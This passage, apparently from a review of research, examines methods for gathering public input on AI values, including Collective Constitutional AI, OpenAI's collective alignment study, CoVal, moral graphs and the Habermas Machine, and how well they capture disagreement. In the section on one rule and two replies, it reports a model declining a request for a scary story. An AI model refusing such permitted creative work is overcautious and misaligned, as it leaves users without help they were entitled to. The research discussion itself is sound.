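Researchers are nevertheless starting to build national differences into models. *PLURAL* (2026) presents a dataset for training country-specific additions to a language model, and compares it with Community Alignment data from India and Brazil. The comparison uses only prompts that annotators wrote themselves, because they had been asked to raise subjects that reflected their values. This gives the model more material about values, but as in PRISM, a difference in the topics people chose could be mistaken for a difference in their preferences.

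## What happens when people give reasons or deliberate

Most of the answers compared so far took people a few seconds, and few people had to explain them. Researchers have also tried slower methods, in which people vote on statements that other participants wrote, explain their choices to an interviewer, or discuss a question until the group can accept a joint text. These methods can clear up misunderstandings that a quick answer would leave in place, but they can also produce artifacts of their own.

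### Voting on each other's rules

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model compares possible answers using a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, had members of the public write such a list. The organizers recruited 1,002 Americans who matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but accepted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI.

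Participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements. They could add their own statements after casting at least 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not put into effect, which left 275 statements. Participants never discussed the rules with each other.

Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. The team scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

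consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, which takes roughly 85% agreement in both groups. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.57 and be left out, although about 83% of all voters would support it, given the groups' actual sizes. This rule is stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". However, it protects a minority only if the software identifies that minority as a group.

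Huang and colleagues also measured polarization on a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25, which means 87.5% of voters are on one side if nobody passes. The team concluded that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave.

That result depends heavily on which statements people voted on. Few people will vote against a rule that AI should be respectful. Two of the researchers' own statements were more divisive. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups, so the team left both out. The final list of 75 principles can't show how much participants disagreed, because the team chose principles that both groups supported.

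### One rule and two replies

The team trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. One of the public's principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles declined. The other model wrote a story about a girl who hears a strange noise while home alone.

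Someone who voted for that rule because they think a chatbot shouldn't frighten people unprompted could easily prefer the story. Another supporter might want the chatbot to decline in case a child is asking. The two would really agree on the rule but choose different replies, so their agreement wouldn't tell a developer how to handle the request. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may share a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to weigh conflicting principles, and the same list includes a principle that it should be as helpful as possible.

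OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each one, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal answer is debatable and had a model write three of the four replies from different points of view.

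OpenAI compared the public's views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Even with an 80% match, participants could often disagree with each other. If 80% of them agreed with the model's ranking of each pair of replies, two participants picked at random would disagree 32% of the time. The match may also be inflated, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

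OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the answers suggested, and deferred or rejected others after an internal review. It didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback methods the company is investing in.

### Reasons for preferring a reply

The same participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good reply, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released as a dataset. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The cleaned data contain about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

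Some of these criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, another was to include the Islamic context, and a third was to point out the drawbacks for women. All three had positive average ratings. However, only the person who wrote in a criterion rated it, so a conflict between two written-in criteria may involve just two people.

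Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. It is easier to use for scoring a model but, like the public list of principles, it leaves out conflicts by design. Hitzig and colleagues describe some of the differences in the full data as irreconcilable.

People sometimes make up reasons after they have chosen. To test whether the criteria were just such after-the-fact reasons, the team used them to score new replies to 140 of the prompts and had 982 people rank those replies. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was about the same for people who had not helped write the criteria. The criteria therefore predicted preferences among new replies, but only weakly. Agreement rose to about 75% when the team used the participants' average ranking instead,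 so the criteria described the group's preferences better than those of individuals.

### What interviews add to recorded choices

Interviews allow follow-up questions that written forms don't. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should get a kidney. Each participant explained three choices. Two of these choices used pairs of patients from the repeated-question research on which people had often changed their answers. Participants split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other.

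People who cared about the same factor often had different reasons. Some counted a patient's drinking against them because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Both groups would favor a patient who never drank over one who still drinks. But they could disagree about a patient who quit years ago, because the risk to the kidney has fallen while the patient's responsibility for the illness is the same. A survey without former drinkers would record the two groups as agreeing.

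Their reasoning also fits poorly with the models that researchers usually fit to such choices. A linear model multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × years of life gained + w₂ × number of dependents + …

Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a linear model. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A linear model has to give the second dependent as much weight as the first, so it would predict that this person favors a patient with two dependents over a patient with one. Comparing such models could make two people appear to disagree when they don't.

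Keswani and colleagues compared participants' explanations with kinds of models from earlier research, not with models of the participants' own choices. The interviews therefore give reason to doubt that the models capture how people think, but they don't show how often the models would pick the wrong patient.

Explanations aren't a perfect record of people's reasoning either. One participant said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then relied on them as a sign of quality of life. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions while talking, and six said they were unsure of their judgments. Some of these people may have been forming their preferences during the interview, in which case the questions helped shape their answers.

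### Looking for shared values behind opposed opinions

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used interviews to look for agreement between people with opposed opinions. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions that a user might ask, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about having an abortion.

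If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they had paid attention to when making similar choices. It turned the answers into a short description of a value. Participants then read AI-written stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

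Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. The researchers argue that many conflicts over values are illusory, because people repeat slogans that don't express what they care about. They say they couldn't resolve a conflict about 4% of the time, and they left those conflicts out.

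The argument is plausible for some disputes about chatbots. Two people who disagree about abortion law may both want a chatbot to help the girl find someone wise to talk to. The developer's question is also how the chatbot should respond. But the participants didn't judge finished replies, and these two people might still disagree about whether the chatbot should mention a clinic.

The procedure also encourages agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge not knowing how far a convincing story could sway people. Showing some participants a story about the opposite change would help test this, because if majorities approved of both changes, the arrows would reflect how the stories were written. An arrow also looks the same whether 51% or 95% of participants supported it.

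Participants chose values from interviews about their own question 38.2% of the time, and values from interviews about other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the descriptions of the values are too broad to distinguish advice about an abortion from an answer about the weapons rioters carried on January 6.

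### When discussion reduces disagreement

Participants in these studies never discussed the questions with one another. The best-known controlled experiment on mediated discussion is about politics. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An AI system drafted statements for the group and predicted which ones members would support most. The members criticized the leading draft, and the system revised it. Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. Views didn't converge in groups whose members only exchanged opinions directly.

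This comparison makes it unlikely that people converged just because they answered twice or read each other's opinions, but it doesn't show that their original disagreement was produced by the way it was measured. Support for the majority's position grew, perhaps because people understood the question better, found the majority's reasons convincing or gave in to a text that seemed to represent the group's view. The revised statements included criticisms from the minority, which is some evidence against simple majority pressure.

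Only the first of these explanations, a misunderstood question, would make the earlier disagreement an artifact. People whose minds were changed by good reasons really disagreed before, and people who conformed may still disagree in private. Disagreement can also fall without anyone changing their answer. Suppose 60 people favor a rule and 40 oppose it, and 20 of the opponents leave because they find the discussion unpleasant. The chance that two randomly chosen participants disagree drops from 48% to 38%. People can also approve a drafted text because it is vague enough for each side to read it in its own way.

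A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would get a clearer explanation of the question, the second would also read other people's reasons, and the third would also learn which view most people hold. If disagreement fell as much in the first group as in the others, misunderstanding would be the likely cause. If it fell much further in the third group, conformity would be a more likely cause. A few weeks later, the researchers could ask everyone again in private, including those who dropped out, and have them choose between specific replies.

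Discussion can also increase disagreement. If the two supporters of the rule against scary replies talked about the ghost story, they would discover that they wanted different things. The vote on the rule had hidden this real disagreement.

### Testing public answers against ethical theory

Even if a disagreement persists after discussion, it doesn't settle what policymakers should do. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose using survey answers as input to deliberation, not as votes. They adapt reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgments about cases.

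The first step is to screen out unreliable answers, such as those that depend on wording, question order or a passing mood. Where possible, citizens' juries also discuss the issue. Policymakers, ethicists and other experts then compare the remaining views with the main ethical theories. They keep a view that several theories support and dismiss one that most theories reject, even if it is popular. Public opinion counts for more when reasonable theories disagree.

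Savulescu and colleagues applied this procedure to the Moral Machine's results using three theories. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being. Under contractualism, it is the one people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the accident. Under the Kantian approach, as they describe it, it is wrong to trade some people's rights for the good of others.

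| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more lives | Rejects, on a strict reading | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Sparing the young | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports if the age gap is large | More deliberation |
| Sparing women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Dismissed |

Their screening of the data was lenient. They considered the preferences robust partly because pictures and written descriptions seemed to produce the same answers. But Awad and colleagues had found stronger effects among visitors who opened the descriptions, and Bigman and Gray had already shown that nearly everyone wants cars to ignore sex when the survey offers that option. A better question would therefore have largely removed the preference that the ethical theories were used to overrule.

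The ethical step also can't show whether a disagreement is real. If experts dismiss a view that people hold after careful thought, those people still hold it, so a study of disagreement has to count them.

An obvious objection is that the procedure gives experts a veto. A view that 90% of people hold on reflection can fail because it conflicts with the theories on the list, which the experts choose. Savulescu and colleagues consider using principles that the public already shares, but they put more weight on theories that moral philosophers take seriously. If the list included Confucian ethics, respect for elders might count against sparing the young. Two countries with the same public opinion could end up with different policies because their experts chose different theories.

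Savulescu and colleagues reply that complex technical questions need detailed deliberation by a small group. They say the experts would test the public's judgments instead of substituting their own, and the resulting policy would still go through the democratic process. They also argue that many people might want a car to spare their own ethnic group first, and that policymakers should ignore that preference however common it is.

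This is a good reason to have some kind of filter, but a filter helps less when the theories conflict. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a popular view that some theories support and others reject. The preference for sparing the young is one such view.
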